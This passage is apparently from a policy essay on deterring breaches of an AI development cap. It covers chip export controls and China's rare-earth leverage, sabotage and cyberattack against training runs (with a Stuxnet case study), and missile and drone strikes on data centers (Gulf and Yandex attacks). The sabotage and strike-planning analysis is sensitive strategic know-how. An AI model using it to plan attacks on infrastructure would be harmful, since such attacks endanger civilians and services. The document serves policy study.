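In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began to require licenses for selling China the most powerful AI chips and the machines to make them, and it said it would refuse most applications. The rule covered chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded by selling China the A800 and H800, which exchanged data more slowly. DeepSeek trained the model behind R1 on H800s. Commerce extended the rule to those chips in October 2023, and Nvidia designed a much weaker chip, the H20. Japan and the Netherlands added their own controls on chipmaking machines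 in 2023, and the United States restricted high-bandwidth memory in December 2024.

Donald Trump's government then changed direction several times. In May 2025 it dropped a rule from the last days of Joe Biden's presidency that would have limited chip sales to most of the world. It stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer in return for 15 percent of the revenue. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which performs more than six times as many operations a second as the H20. *Sharper* (2026), a digest from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, reports that two new policies have since allowed these sales, with the US government taking a quarter share.

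Chinese companies could also get around the rules by renting time abroad on leading Nvidia chips they couldn't legally buy, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains. Some got the chips themselves. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If half the power goes to cooling and other equipment, the rest could run about a million H100s.

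On November 16, 2026, just before the Shenzhen summit, Commerce announced a rule that treats remote access to powerful chips as an export, so Chinese companies need a license to rent large blocks of them. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the rule also requires licenses for five more countries. The rule took effect on November 19, but data center owners have 90 days to get a license or cut off their customers. By early December, SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of delayed or canceled cloud business. It expects Chinese laboratories to train their models at home and run them on chips overseas.

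Enforcement is still a problem. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats have asked for records on whether officials mishandled an investigation in Singapore into diverted Nvidia chips.

### China's answer

China's strongest economic weapon is its hold on rare earths, a group of 17 metals that manufacturers need for powerful magnets and other products. China refines more than 90 percent of the world's supply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

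In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs, China began to require licenses for exporting seven rare earths, including two needed to make the best magnets for cars and missiles. The next month, Ford closed a Chicago factory for a week because it was short of magnets. At the end of September, the United States extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted Chinese firms. Ten days later, China announced controls on five more rare earths and on foreign products containing Chinese rare earths. The United States has long applied its chip rules to foreign products in the same way.

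Trump and Xi agreed on a truce at the end of October. China suspended its new controls for a year, and the United States suspended its new blacklist rule about six weeks after introducing it. China kept its April license requirements, and the United States kept its controls on the most advanced chips, so China's counter-pressure reversed only the latest American cutoff.

The truce was due to end in November 2026, but both governments extended it before the Shenzhen summit, according to Fitzgerald's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026) reports that China's two-month extension also covers industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology. A separate suspension, which covers minerals chipmakers use such as gallium and germanium, now ends on January 27, according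 to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026).

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| November 9, 2026 | China extends its suspension of the newer rare-earth controls |
| November 16 | The United States announces its rule on renting chips |
| January 10, 2027 | China's rare-earth suspension ends |
| January 27 | China's suspension on gallium, germanium and similar materials ends |
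| February 17 | Data center owners must have a license or cut off Chinese customers |

Both Chinese suspensions run out before the American deadline. China can therefore threaten to bring back its mineral controls while the United States still has time to soften the rule. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) says that American officials were preparing for a Chinese response and that the administration was divided over chip sales.

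### Why cutoffs are hard to threaten

A state can't threaten to cut off what it has already cut off. If China joined a cap, the United States could hardly deter a breach by threatening to withhold chips that it already refuses to sell. Hufbauer and colleagues describe the same problem with North Korea and Iran, where long-standing American sanctions had left little trade to stop. The new rule on renting removes another possible threat in the same way. The United States could still use existing controls in a negotiation by offering to lift them in return for a cap. A later breach would bring them back, perhaps automatically.

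If the United States lifts export controls and sells China chips such as the H200, China has future deliveries to lose if it breaches a cap. But each chip sold also adds to the stock that would keep running after a cutoff, which makes the cutoff less effective. Supplying only declared data centers would help, as long as inspectors could stay there.

A second difficulty is that the target can retaliate, which raises the punisher's direct cost, C, in the deterrence model. C is small in most of the cases behind the sanctions research because the targets were much smaller than the senders. China can stop American factories within weeks, while a chip cutoff takes months or years to do comparable damage to an AI project, so the United States may be hurt first even if it starts the exchange. American leaders would have to accept that damage for longer than Chinese leaders expected them to.

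Repeated cutoffs also encourage the target to make its own goods. China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, but the American controls gave Chinese companies a strong reason to buy Huawei chips they might otherwise have ignored. In 2025 Chinese officials even discouraged companies from buying the H20 after the United States had allowed its sale again. Threatening a cutoff works only while the target still wants the goods. China's rare-earth controls also lose force with use. In July 2025, three months after the first of them, the Pentagon bought a stake in MP Materials, an American rare-earth company.

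### The case for the controls

Supporters of the controls reply that a partial cutoff can still be worthwhile. CNAS says the controls have left China short of compute and that Chinese developers have turned to "adversarial distillation", extracting the abilities of American models by using them without permission. Companies with plenty of chips would have less need to do this. Egan and Sanders argue in the same digest that selling H200s threatens one of America's main advantages.

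How long a compute shortage delays a developer depends on how quickly algorithms improve. A developer with a tenth of its rival's compute can reach the same ability once its methods are ten times as efficient. This takes about two years and one month if efficiency triples each year, as the MIRI draft assumes, and less than seven months if it improves sixtyfold each year, the highest rate Barnett cites. A six-month lead, the draft's guess for the gap in 2025, may be enough for a government to detect a breach and decide what to do.

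Controls on chipmaking machines could widen the gap. Egan and another CNAS researcher, Michelle Nie, argue that these controls limit what China can produce for years, whereas chip controls limit what it can buy today. Machine controls would also slow China's move toward self-sufficiency. But they are nearly useless as a response to a breach because they take so long to have an effect. A state would have to impose them years in advance, which would leave it with less to threaten later.

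Compute shortages may hurt a state breaking a cap more than a company that is behind in an ordinary race. The company can distill a better model, but the state is trying to build something nobody else has, so once it passes the best existing models it has nothing left to copy and needs compute of its own.

China already has so much compute that an export cutoff may come too late. If one project could gather the country's restricted chips, equivalent to about a million H100s, and run them at half their peak speed for three months, it could complete a run of nearly 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, almost 4,000 times the MIRI draft's limit. The chips are probably scattered among many owners, so gathering them would take time and might attract attention. But a cutoff that began on the first day of the run would not stop it.

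## Covert sabotage and cyberattack

Sabotage can affect chips that are already running, which an export cutoff does little about. A rival could corrupt the forbidden model during training, damage the chips, interrupt the power or recruit someone on the staff. Secret sabotage is less likely to start a war than a missile strike is, and it can work faster than sanctions. But it mostly causes delay, and a developer that keeps copies of its work can recover from much of the damage.

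### What sabotage would aim at

The possible targets that Hendrycks and colleagues list fall into four groups.

| Target | What the developer would lose | How it would recover |
|---|---|---|
| The training process, including data and software | Work done since the damage began | Find the fault, go back to an earlier saved copy and train again |
| Chips | Computing capacity | Replace the chips, if it can get them, or carry on with fewer |
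| Power and cooling | Use of the data center during repairs | Repair the equipment or move the work elsewhere |
| People | Staff, secrets and trust | Vet or replace staff and restrict access, which slows everybody down |

Saved copies of a model make sabotage of the training process easier to undo. According to MIRI's essay on deterrence, developers track a model's performance closely during training and can return to the last good version. The delay is roughly the time the damage goes unnoticed plus the time needed to find and fix the cause. Suppose a saboteur damages a 120-day run on day 40. If the developer notices on day 54 and needs a week to find the fault, it restarts from the copy saved on day 40 and finishes three weeks late. If it notices only at the end of the run, it finishes almost three months late. A developer that can't tell when the damage began may have to restart from an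 even earlier copy.

Developers also get a lot of practice recovering from ordinary breakdowns. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 H100s, the run was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in one 54-day period, or almost eight times a day, mostly because of faulty hardware. The system still spent more than 90 percent of that time on useful training. If a saboteur had doubled the number of interruptions, the run would have slowed by only about another tenth, and the engineers would surely have noticed.

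Damage to equipment can last longer. A developer can't restore a ruined chip from a backup, and large electrical transformers can take years to replace. But the damage has to be widespread. MIRI's essay notes that a big project may use different kinds of hardware run by different organizations, and that operators who spot an attack can limit it by switching machines off.

Insiders can do harm that outsiders can't, and a laboratory that discovered a saboteur among its staff would become suspicious of the rest. The restrictions that followed might delay its work more than the sabotage did.

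### Stuxnet

The best evidence on how much time sabotage can gain comes from Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel used against Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The plant's centrifuges spin uranium gas at high speed to concentrate the type of uranium used in reactor fuel and, at higher concentrations, in bombs. Stuxnet interfered with the centrifuges' speed and hid this from the operators. The political scientist Lindsay calls it the first computer network attack known to have caused physical damage across a border.

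Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, according to *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010). That was between 11 and 12 percent of the 8,692 installed at the peak in November 2009. If the attackers meant to destroy all the centrifuges quickly, they failed. Albright and his colleagues thought the attack might have succeeded, at least for a while, if the aim was only to break some machines and slow Iran down unnoticed.

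Stuxnet may not have broken all 1,000 centrifuges. These centrifuges were unreliable, and officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) said that up to 10 percent could fail in an ordinary year. At that rate, Iran lost as many centrifuges within a few months as it would normally lose in about 14. Albright and colleagues also considered badly made parts as an explanation. They found Stuxnet a plausible cause but could not confirm that the plant used the equipment the worm was designed to attack.

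Iran's output of enriched uranium rose during the same months. The sabotage may still have limited production, since output remained far below what the machines were designed to produce, and in August 2010 six groups of centrifuges in the worst-hit part of the plant, about 1,000 machines, were still out of use.

Estimates of how much time Iran lost vary widely. The security company Kaspersky Lab suggested that Stuxnet might have set back Iran's progress toward a bomb by five years or more. *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (Slayton, 2017) puts the delay at less than three months. Lindsay, as quoted by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, concluded that Stuxnet caused at best "only a temporary slow-down in the enrichment rate itself."

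Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, went further and argued that the attack may have helped Iran. Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?* gives her reasons. The IAEA's figures show the plant's performance improving every year, and Iran became more careful about protecting its nuclear sites. Other countries also believed the program had suffered a major setback, so Iran could continue under less scrutiny.

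Barzashka concedes that output might have grown faster without Stuxnet. The dispute is so hard to settle mainly because nobody can observe how the plant would have done if it hadn't been attacked. But a delay of a few months fits the figures much better than one of five years. According to Cato, Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 kilograms in 2013.

Stuxnet was also expensive. Slayton estimates that it probably cost the attackers far more than it cost Iran, mostly because they had to learn how the plant worked. Engineers share much of that knowledge without writing it down, so hackers can't steal it from a computer. But both sides valued the fate of the nuclear program much more than the money they spent, and a state that feared a rival's superintelligence would presumably pay even more.

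An attack that destroyed 11 percent of an AI project's chips would lengthen a four-month training run by about two weeks. If the developer's chip supply was doubling every year, it would make up the loss in around two months. Under an effective export cutoff, the developer couldn't replace the chips, so hardware sabotage and an export cutoff work better together than either does alone.

### What a delay is worth

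In the fast breakout from earlier sections, the rival decides what to do in month 2.5, two weeks before the violator finishes. Suppose the rival had prepared a cyberattack years earlier, and it set the violator's project back by three months, slightly more than Slayton's estimate for Stuxnet. The violator would then finish in month 6. A well-prepared rival that started racing in month 2.5 would finish in month 6.5, so the violator would lead for two weeks instead of three and a half months.

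Sabotage can therefore be useful even if it only causes a delay, provided the saboteur uses the extra time. Barnett and Scher question whether governments would have the methods ready soon enough. Hendrycks and Khoja are more confident, because military cyber units routinely prepare attacks on rivals' technology.

Preparation is also dangerous. Slayton explains that breaking into a network to gather intelligence looks the same as breaking in to attack it, because only the intruder's intent differs. A state that entered a rival's data centers only to check compliance with a cap could appear to be about to sabotage them.

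The deterrence model shows why a state might carry out sabotage even if threatening it would not deter a breach. Suppose covert sabotage has a direct cost of 5 and a 0.5 percent risk of a war that would cost the punisher 1,000, for a total expected cost of 10. If the sabotage prevents 30 percent of a harm of 80, it saves the punisher 24, so the punisher will carry it out. The violator expects to gain 100 from the breach, and sabotage would take away 30 percent of that gain plus perhaps 10 in wasted money. With a 90 percent chance of detection and a 90 percent chance of sabotage after detection, its expected loss is 0.9 × 0.9 × 40, or about 32. This is less than the gain, so the violator will still breach the cap.

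Even perfect sabotage would not by itself deter this violator. If the attack removed the whole gain, the expected loss would still be only 81, not counting wasted money. Iskander Rehman and his colleagues at RAND make a related objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state loses its AI program whether it gives the program up or suffers a successful attack, so it might as well try to keep it.

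Hendrycks and Khoja answer that even if nobody carries out the threat, a violator would have to spend money and time protecting its project, leaving less for research. The model subtracts this burden in full from the violator's gain, because it applies whether or not the rival notices the breach. But protection would have to reduce the gain by almost 68 to deter the violator in this example, and it would make the sabotage less effective. Hendrycks and Khoja also suggest that threatening only the riskiest kinds of development, such as fully automated AI research, could push a determined state toward safer methods. This may be a more realistic aim than getting it to abandon the project.

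### Evidence from tabletop exercises

No state has publicly admitted sabotaging another's leading AI project, so some of the evidence comes from games. David Abecassis, who wrote MIRI's essay, describes two tabletop exercises, Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027. In these, the American and Chinese sides commonly used covert sabotage against each other's AI projects, and both continued to make progress, but more slowly. Abecassis had not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI development, though he calls this "a limited sample".

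A larger sample might not help much, because somebody has to decide whether each act of sabotage works. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game designed mainly for teaching, about a race between two governments and two technology companies. Each team has a "cyber power" score. The teams choose their actions in secret, and a facilitator then decides the outcomes all at once. The published lessons come from three senior facilitators' recollections of the games.

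If sabotage rarely stops a project in games like this, that may be because the facilitators don't expect it to, or because they don't want the game to end in the second round, before players have learned much. The exercises are better evidence about players' choices. Players who are put in charge of a country and told that a rival is pulling ahead seem to turn to sabotage readily, and they don't give up their own project when a rival sabotages it.

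### Why secret methods make poor threats

A state can display its missiles without making them less dangerous, but if it reveals a hidden way into a rival's network to prove that it has one, the rival can close it. If the state keeps it secret, the rival may not believe it exists.

Using the method has the same drawback. Iran's leaders said they had discovered the attack and taken precautions, and Barzashka thinks Stuxnet made later cyberattacks on Iranian nuclear sites more difficult. Barnett and Scher suggest that states could eventually run out of sabotage methods as each side strengthens its defenses. If a state had five ways into a rival's AI project, and each could cause three months of delay before the rival closed it, the state could impose 15 months in total. If it used one of them as a demonstration, the other four could impose only 12 months.

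Slayton notes that a government that keeps a software flaw secret for later use also leaves its own companies exposed to it.

A government can get around part of this problem by making a general threat. Its rivals know that it has skilled hackers and has used them before, so it doesn't need to reveal a particular weapon. The threat may persuade a rival that some sabotage is likely, but the rival still can't tell whether its project would be delayed by a week or a year. If it badly wants the project to succeed, it will probably assume the shorter delay.

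The violator may also learn nothing from sabotage that nobody claims. If a training run goes wrong and the engineers blame a software bug, they will fix the bug and start again, and the government won't connect the failure with its breach of the cap. Iran was replacing broken centrifuges long before it publicly blamed an attack, and its centrifuges had always broken often enough for this to seem normal.

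A victim that knows it has been attacked may still blame the wrong country. Wildeford and Delaney warn in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that advanced AI could imitate another state's coding style and methods. If the United States and China agreed to a cap, a third country that wanted it to collapse could sabotage one of them and leave evidence pointing to the other.

In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises, players acting as senior American officials had to recommend a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They favored very different and incompatible responses depending on whether they thought the attack came from China, terrorists or an AI acting by itself. RAND ran the scenario four times, so the exercises provide little evidence of how often real officials would misidentify the attacker.

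States may also confuse attacks with accidents. Hendrycks and colleagues regard the unpredictability of training as an advantage for the saboteur, since even a run without bugs can turn out worse than expected. But for the same reason, a state that expects sabotage may see it in ordinary bad luck, particularly during a crisis. With eight breakdowns a day, some days will look suspicious by chance. A government that had threatened sabotage could then face retaliation for something it hadn't done, and would find it hard to prove its innocence without revealing its hackers' actual activities.

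A saboteur who wants an attack to look like bad luck also has to keep the damage small enough to be believable, so the attacks most likely to stay secret are the least likely to stop a project. Larger attacks lose the protection of secrecy, and the target can threaten to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney think the American threat of a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack might deter China from attacking an American AI project, because Chinese leaders could prefer risking American dominance to risking nuclear war.

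The United States has been less clear about how it would respond to attacks on its AI industry in particular. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls this a significant gap. It recommends a detailed and largely classified plan for officials, together with a short public statement that commits the country to specific responses, such as sanctions, without revealing the whole plan. Such a statement might protect American laboratories from a reckless rival, but if the United States were breaking a cap, it would also protect that breach from retaliation.

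### Denial without attribution

Hendrycks and Khoja say that objections about attribution mistakenly apply the standards of nuclear deterrence to sabotage. Nuclear deterrence depends on striking back at the right country. Sabotage is meant to stop an AI project from succeeding, and a corrupted model is just as useless if nobody knows who corrupted it. To be deterred from starting a project, a state only has to expect that someone will interfere.

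This is a good answer as far as denial goes. If three forbidden projects in a row had failed, a government might well hesitate to pay for a fourth, even if it didn't know whether the Americans, the Chinese or its own engineers were responsible. But the argument depends on sabotage making projects fail, and the evidence from Stuxnet and the exercises suggests that it usually just delays them. A government that has lost three months for unknown reasons is more likely to replace staff than to abandon the project.

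Another part of Hendrycks and Khoja's proposal depends on attribution. They want states to start with mild interference, to signal that the rival has crossed a line and that worse may follow. This signal is of little use if the rival mistakes the interference for a power fault or doesn't know who caused it.

A saboteur could deal with this by admitting responsibility in private. The violator would know who had attacked it, why, and what would make it stop, while both governments could avoid a public confrontation. But the violator would immediately start looking for the weakness that the attack exploited, and it could publish the admission if it wanted sympathy from other countries or an excuse to leave the cap. Private admission therefore suits a state with several methods of sabotage left, while a state with only one might do better to use it silently and hope for the longest possible delay.

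### How AI changes attack and defence

Slayton argued in 2017 that skilled labor was the main cost of cyber operations for both attackers and defenders. Both needed people who could find the same flaws, and defenders also needed people who could fix them. AI that does this work cheaply helps both sides, so its effect on the balance between attack and defense depends on which side it helps more.

Her picture of attackers and defenders hunting for the same hidden flaws can be quantified. Suppose a system has n flaws, the attacker finds each one with probability a, and the defender fails to fix each one with probability m. If these chances are independent, the attacker has at least one way in with probability 1 − (1 − a × m)ⁿ. The examples below use invented values, with n = 100 in each case.

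| | Attacker finds a flaw | Defender fails to fix it | Attacker has a way in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 5% | 10% | 39% |
| AI helps only the attacker | 50% | 10% | 99% |
| AI helps both equally | 50% | 1% | 39% |
| AI helps the defender more | 50% | 0.1% | 5% |

When the attacker becomes ten times as good at finding flaws, the defender must miss only a tenth as many to keep the odds of a successful attack the same. The defender can take its time and examine its whole system, while the attacker sees only part of it, but finding a flaw doesn't help the defender until somebody repairs it.

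Hendrycks and colleagues note that frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, can become quite hard to attack, while the systems that run power grids and water plants may go unpatched for years because some must run without interruption and others come from companies that no longer exist. An AI laboratory might therefore use AI to protect its training software fairly well and still depend on an electricity supplier that can't protect its own. The danger would then shift from the model toward the power and cooling, where an attack is harder to hide and may also affect hospitals or homes.

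The attacker would still need to know how the equipment behaves. Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI to reduce the need for human specialists, but AI can't easily learn what engineers have never written down. The need for this unwritten knowledge probably protects an unusual plant like Natanz better than a data center full of standard equipment.

*Red Kraken*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a July exercise set in summer 2027, in which members of two committees of the House of Representatives played the American government. An AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played the Chinese government. CSIS ran the exercise because it thinks AI-enabled threats are evolving rapidly and wants to improve American defenses. An agent like this can help defenders prepare, but a government could also use one to plan a real campaign.

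AI should help developers recover faster too, mainly by shortening the time that damage goes unnoticed. If AI agents had caught the fault in the 120-day run after two days instead of 14, the developer would have lost nine days instead of 21. But agents might miss damage designed to escape them. The 79 percent success rate that OpenAI reported for checks on training runs comes from ordinary research work, where nobody was trying to fool the agents. Faster checks also don't shorten the time it takes to replace a burned-out transformer.

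## Physical strikes on data centers

A missile strike breaks far more equipment at once than a cyberattack can, and it doesn't depend on a hidden way into the violator's network. It is also one of the few responses that could arrive in time in the fast breakout from earlier sections, where the rival decides on a response two weeks before the violator finishes. But a strike can't be disguised as a software bug, and attacking a nuclear-armed country's territory could start a war.

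### What a strike could destroy

The damage depends mostly on how far the violator has got.

| When the strike lands | What the violator loses | What it probably keeps |
|---|---|---|
| During construction | The building, its power equipment and any chips already inside | Undelivered chips, plans and staff |
| During training | Many of the chips, and the work since the last copy saved elsewhere | Older copies of the model and the training methods |
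| After training | Chips for running the model widely and training a successor | The model itself, if anyone copied the weights |

In the slow breakout, the rival makes up its mind in month 11, a month before the secret data center is ready. Suppose the violator needs a year to rebuild after a strike. If the rival bombs the site at once, the violator finishes in month 35 instead of month 24, a delay of 11 months. If the rival waits until month 15 to be surer of its evidence, the strike interrupts training and delays the violator by 12 months, or 15 if it had saved no copy of the model elsewhere. The rival therefore loses nothing by waiting, as long as it strikes before training ends in month 16. After that, no strike can stop the model from existing.

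In the fast breakout, the violator is using chips it already has, probably in several places, and has two weeks of work left. If the work slows in proportion to the chips lost, destroying half of them adds only two weeks. Destroying 90 percent adds four and a half months, so the violator would finish in month 7.5, a month after a well-prepared rival that had started racing in month 2.5. A strike could therefore matter a great deal, but only if the attacker found and destroyed nearly all the chips.

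### The attacks in the Gulf

Until 2026, there was almost no evidence of how bombing affects a large commercial data center. The first major case came after the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February. In March, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* (2026). The explosions also cut the power, and water from the fire suppression systems caused further damage.

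Banks and payment platforms in the region lost service. A month later, according to the Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare*, another attack damaged an Oracle data center in Dubai, and Iran then declared 18 large technology companies legitimate military targets. The attacks were a poorly targeted way to punish the United States, because although the listed companies were mostly American, many of the people who couldn't reach their banks lived in the Gulf.

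Six months later, on September 15, Amazon said that it had permanently lost the customer data in one of its UAE zones and in all of its Bahrain zones, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia’s internet into crisis* (2026). (A zone is one or more data centers with their own power supply.) Recovery work on two other UAE zones was unfinished. The Council on Foreign Relations describes the loss more narrowly, as data that customers had kept only at two of the damaged facilities. It also quotes Amazon as saying that most customers had restarted in other regions from backups or data they could still copy.

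The attacks have raised insurance costs and made the Gulf a more expensive place for AI data centers. The UAE is reportedly reviewing its plans for Stargate UAE, an AI campus that was originally meant to cover ten square miles and that Iran has threatened by name. In October, Iran's security chief warned that data centers and undersea cables would be targets if fighting resumed. But investors haven't left, and Saudi Arabia and Oman are still committing to data centers that need several gigawatts each.

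### The attacks on Yandex

Russia struck Ukrainian data centers in September and called the strikes a "mandatory digital detox". Ukraine responded in October with three drone attacks on Yandex, which runs Russia's main search engine, a large cloud business, and taxi, food delivery, payment and email services.

| Date | Site | Result |
|---|---|---|
| October 8 | Sasovo, Ryazan region | Shut down completely |
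| October 9 | Kaluga | Several modules knocked out |
| October 11 | Vladimir region | Shut down completely |

Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026) puts Yandex's total at six data centers. Meduza's other account calls these the six "major" ones and separately mentions servers that Yandex set up in Kazakhstan in 2024. Ukraine therefore hit half of Yandex's major data centers in Russia and a somewhat smaller share of all its sites.

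Yandex regularly ran drills in which it shut down one of the six sites and moved the load to the others. That works when one site fails, but after the third attack the company had no spare capacity left, and its cloud went into emergency mode. People couldn't call taxis, pay for things or open their email. The outages also affected banks, retailers, news sites, an airport in St. Petersburg and services that people with diabetes use to monitor their glucose. Users had trouble in at least six countries. Two Russian government systems, for veterinary oversight and for tracing pesticides, also went into emergency mode.

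Consumer services began to return within days, but replacing the hardware will take much longer. The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026) cites an industry source who told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that deliveries could take up to six months. Other people in the market thought it nearly impossible to buy many servers before the end of the year. Yandex withdrew its revenue forecast on October 29. It also rewrote its user agreement to disclaim liability for drone and missile attacks.

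Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) reports that engineers had restored access to 97.16 percent of the customer data in the cloud by November 10. The remaining 2.84 percent, perhaps 100,000 terabytes, is gone, because the equipment was too badly damaged and the customers had no backups. Customers who had used Yandex's backup tools lost nothing. A government would surely back up its most important AI project, so the deleted data is a poor guide to how much a strike would harm it.

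Yandex trains its models on three supercomputers, all of which were at the sites that Ukraine attacked. They run on Nvidia A100s, an older American chip that Russia can't easily buy. At first, nobody outside the company knew whether the supercomputers had survived. By October 26 Yandex had moved all three to a new location, so presumably much of the hardware still worked.

Even a large number of computers can be trucked away after a strike. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, so 100,000 H100s would weigh roughly 1,600 tons and fill about 80 trucks. It is harder to find another building with at least 70 megawatts of power and enough cooling. A state that had prepared an empty one could recover much faster from a strike on its power equipment. To be sure of a long delay, the attacker has to destroy the chips, which means hitting the halls that house them and not only the transformers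 outside.

### What Ukraine's retaliation deterred

Ukraine described its attacks as retaliation in kind, which makes them the closest thing so far to a test of threats against data centers. The result is discouraging because Russia began hitting Ukrainian data centers even though Ukraine had shown for years that its drones could reach targets deep inside Russia. Russian leaders either didn't expect Ukraine to strike data centers in return or weren't worried enough about it to hold back.

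The following week, Ukraine struck another data center, which Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was still building. If Ukraine meant to offer to stop when Russia stopped, three attacks in four days and then a fourth gave Russia little time to accept. Ukraine may have cared more about the damage than about any bargain, as would be normal in a war. Yandex hosted many everyday services for Russians, and the Council on Foreign Relations expects the loss to set back Russian AI, which was already years behind, even further.

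The clearest change in behavior after the attacks was among the owners of other Russian data centers. To make further attacks harder, they started buying protection against drones, and some are strengthening the defenses around their outdoor power and cooling equipment.

Neither case is much evidence of whether a state would carry out such a strike in peacetime, because both attackers were already at war and didn't risk starting one. The United States or China would have to weigh that risk before bombing the other over a training run. Russia didn't use its nuclear weapons in response to the strike on Yandex, which is mildly reassuring, but Yandex is a search and taxi company, not a project to build superintelligence.

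### What carries over to frontier AI

The most advanced AI data centers share the weaknesses of the ones that Iran and Ukraine hit. They are enormous, they can't move, and they depend on power lines, cooling and water supplies that an attacker can also target. Replacing them is slow because chips, transformers and trained builders are scarce. The data centers are also becoming more concentrated. The Modern War Institute lists American plans, including an 11-gigawatt site in Texas and a 7.2-gigawatt one in Montana. If a country trains its best models at a handful of sites like these, an attacker would probably have only a few targets to hit.

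A great power's data centers would be much harder to reach, though. Yandex evidently hadn't designed its buildings with drones in mind, and Amazon's were within easy range of Iran. The Modern War Institute expects American and Chinese sites deep inside their borders to be safe from all but the most aggressive attacks. Distance doesn't fully protect a site, as Ukraine showed in June 2025 when it smuggled more than 100 small drones into Russia in trucks and used them against bombers at airfields thousands of kilometers from the front. Drones that small can wreck a parked aircraft, but they would have difficulty destroying a data hall the size of several football fields.

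Spare sites are a bigger problem for the attacker. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, models how bombing would affect each country's progress toward superintelligence. It combines forecasts of how fast computing power will grow, estimates of how that power is spread among sites, and a model of how fast algorithms improve. It then removes various shares of the computing power and calculates how much later the country would reach a given level of ability.

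Bombing data centers alone does little to limit a fast-growing country's compute, even when it destroys 90 percent of it, because most of the compute the country will use hasn't been built yet. Suppose a country's compute doubles every year, a strike destroys 90 percent of it, and new chips keep arriving as planned. A year later, the country would have 10 percent more compute than it had before the strike.

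| Compute the project needs | Delay if the strike hits data centers only | Delay if chip supply also falls by 90 percent |
|---|---|---|
| As much as the country has today | 11 months | 3.3 years |
| Twice as much | 6 months | 3.3 years |
| Eight times as much | 2 months | 3.3 years |

Two more years of growth would make the loss almost irrelevant if the factories survived, but if they were destroyed too, the country would stay 3.3 years behind until somebody rebuilt them. In the fuller model, too, attacks on the few plants that make and package advanced chips cause longer delays, nearly ten times as long at their peak. However, these attacks work best early, before there is much evidence of danger, because by the time a government has good reason to be frightened, its rival has already installed most of the chips it needs.

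Better algorithms shorten all of these delays. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, the 3.3 years in the right-hand column shrink to about 15 months. At Barnett's highest estimate of sixtyfold a year, they shrink to less than six months. Both figures are too low because they are calculated as if research continued at the same pace after the bombing, when researchers also need chips for their experiments.

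The victim can also pool its surviving compute in its leading AI project. Suppose that project had 20 percent of the country's compute before the strike. If the strike destroys 90 percent of the country's compute and the government gives the project nine-tenths of the rest, the project ends up with 9 percent of the original total, a little under half of what it had. If the strike destroys only half, the project ends up with 45 percent, more than twice what it had. In *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI?*, pooling nearly cancels the effect of a combined strike on data centers and factories, and some of the weaker strikes leave the leading laboratory better off. A blockade of Taiwan, for example, might frighten the American government into a national project it would not otherwise have started.

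In the model, the longest delays come from a campaign that keeps destroying 90 percent of new compute every month, but no attack in the last year before superintelligence delays it by more than three years. The overall estimate for physical strikes is a delay of roughly one to five years, which would require hitting several dozen targets in a nuclear-armed country. The model assumes that the victim keeps building data centers on the original schedule. This probably makes strikes look weaker than they are, because investors and insurers would likely pull out after a bombing and the government would have to pay instead. The model also assumes that every strike finds its targets, which makes strikes look stronger.

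The United States could also threaten strikes more credibly than China could. An American strike on China would be extremely difficult, but a Chinese strike on the United States might be close to impossible, because the United States has much more compute spread over many more places and China is less able to fight far from home. If China bombed Taiwan's chip factories, it would damage its own chip supply too. A cap enforced by the threat of bombing would therefore constrain China more than the United States, and China would have little reason to agree to it.

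### Burying and hardening data centers

A state that expects an attack can protect its data centers, and cheap defenses might be enough against cheap weapons. Iranian-designed long-range drones carry around 50 kilograms of explosive, and concrete walls, netting, jammers and guns can stop many of them or limit the damage. A Tomahawk cruise missile carries about 450 kilograms, and the largest American bunker-busting bomb weighs more than 13 tons, so protecting a site against the United States requires putting it underground.

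A state could put a data center's chips under a mountain, but the cooling towers, power lines and water intake would have to stay outside. Iran buried its uranium enrichment plant at Fordow under about 80 meters of rock, but centrifuges use little electricity and give off little heat. A site with 100,000 H100s could draw about 140 megawatts, if half the power goes to cooling and other equipment, and nearly all of that ends up as heat. Removing the heat by evaporation would take about 5,000 tons of water a day.

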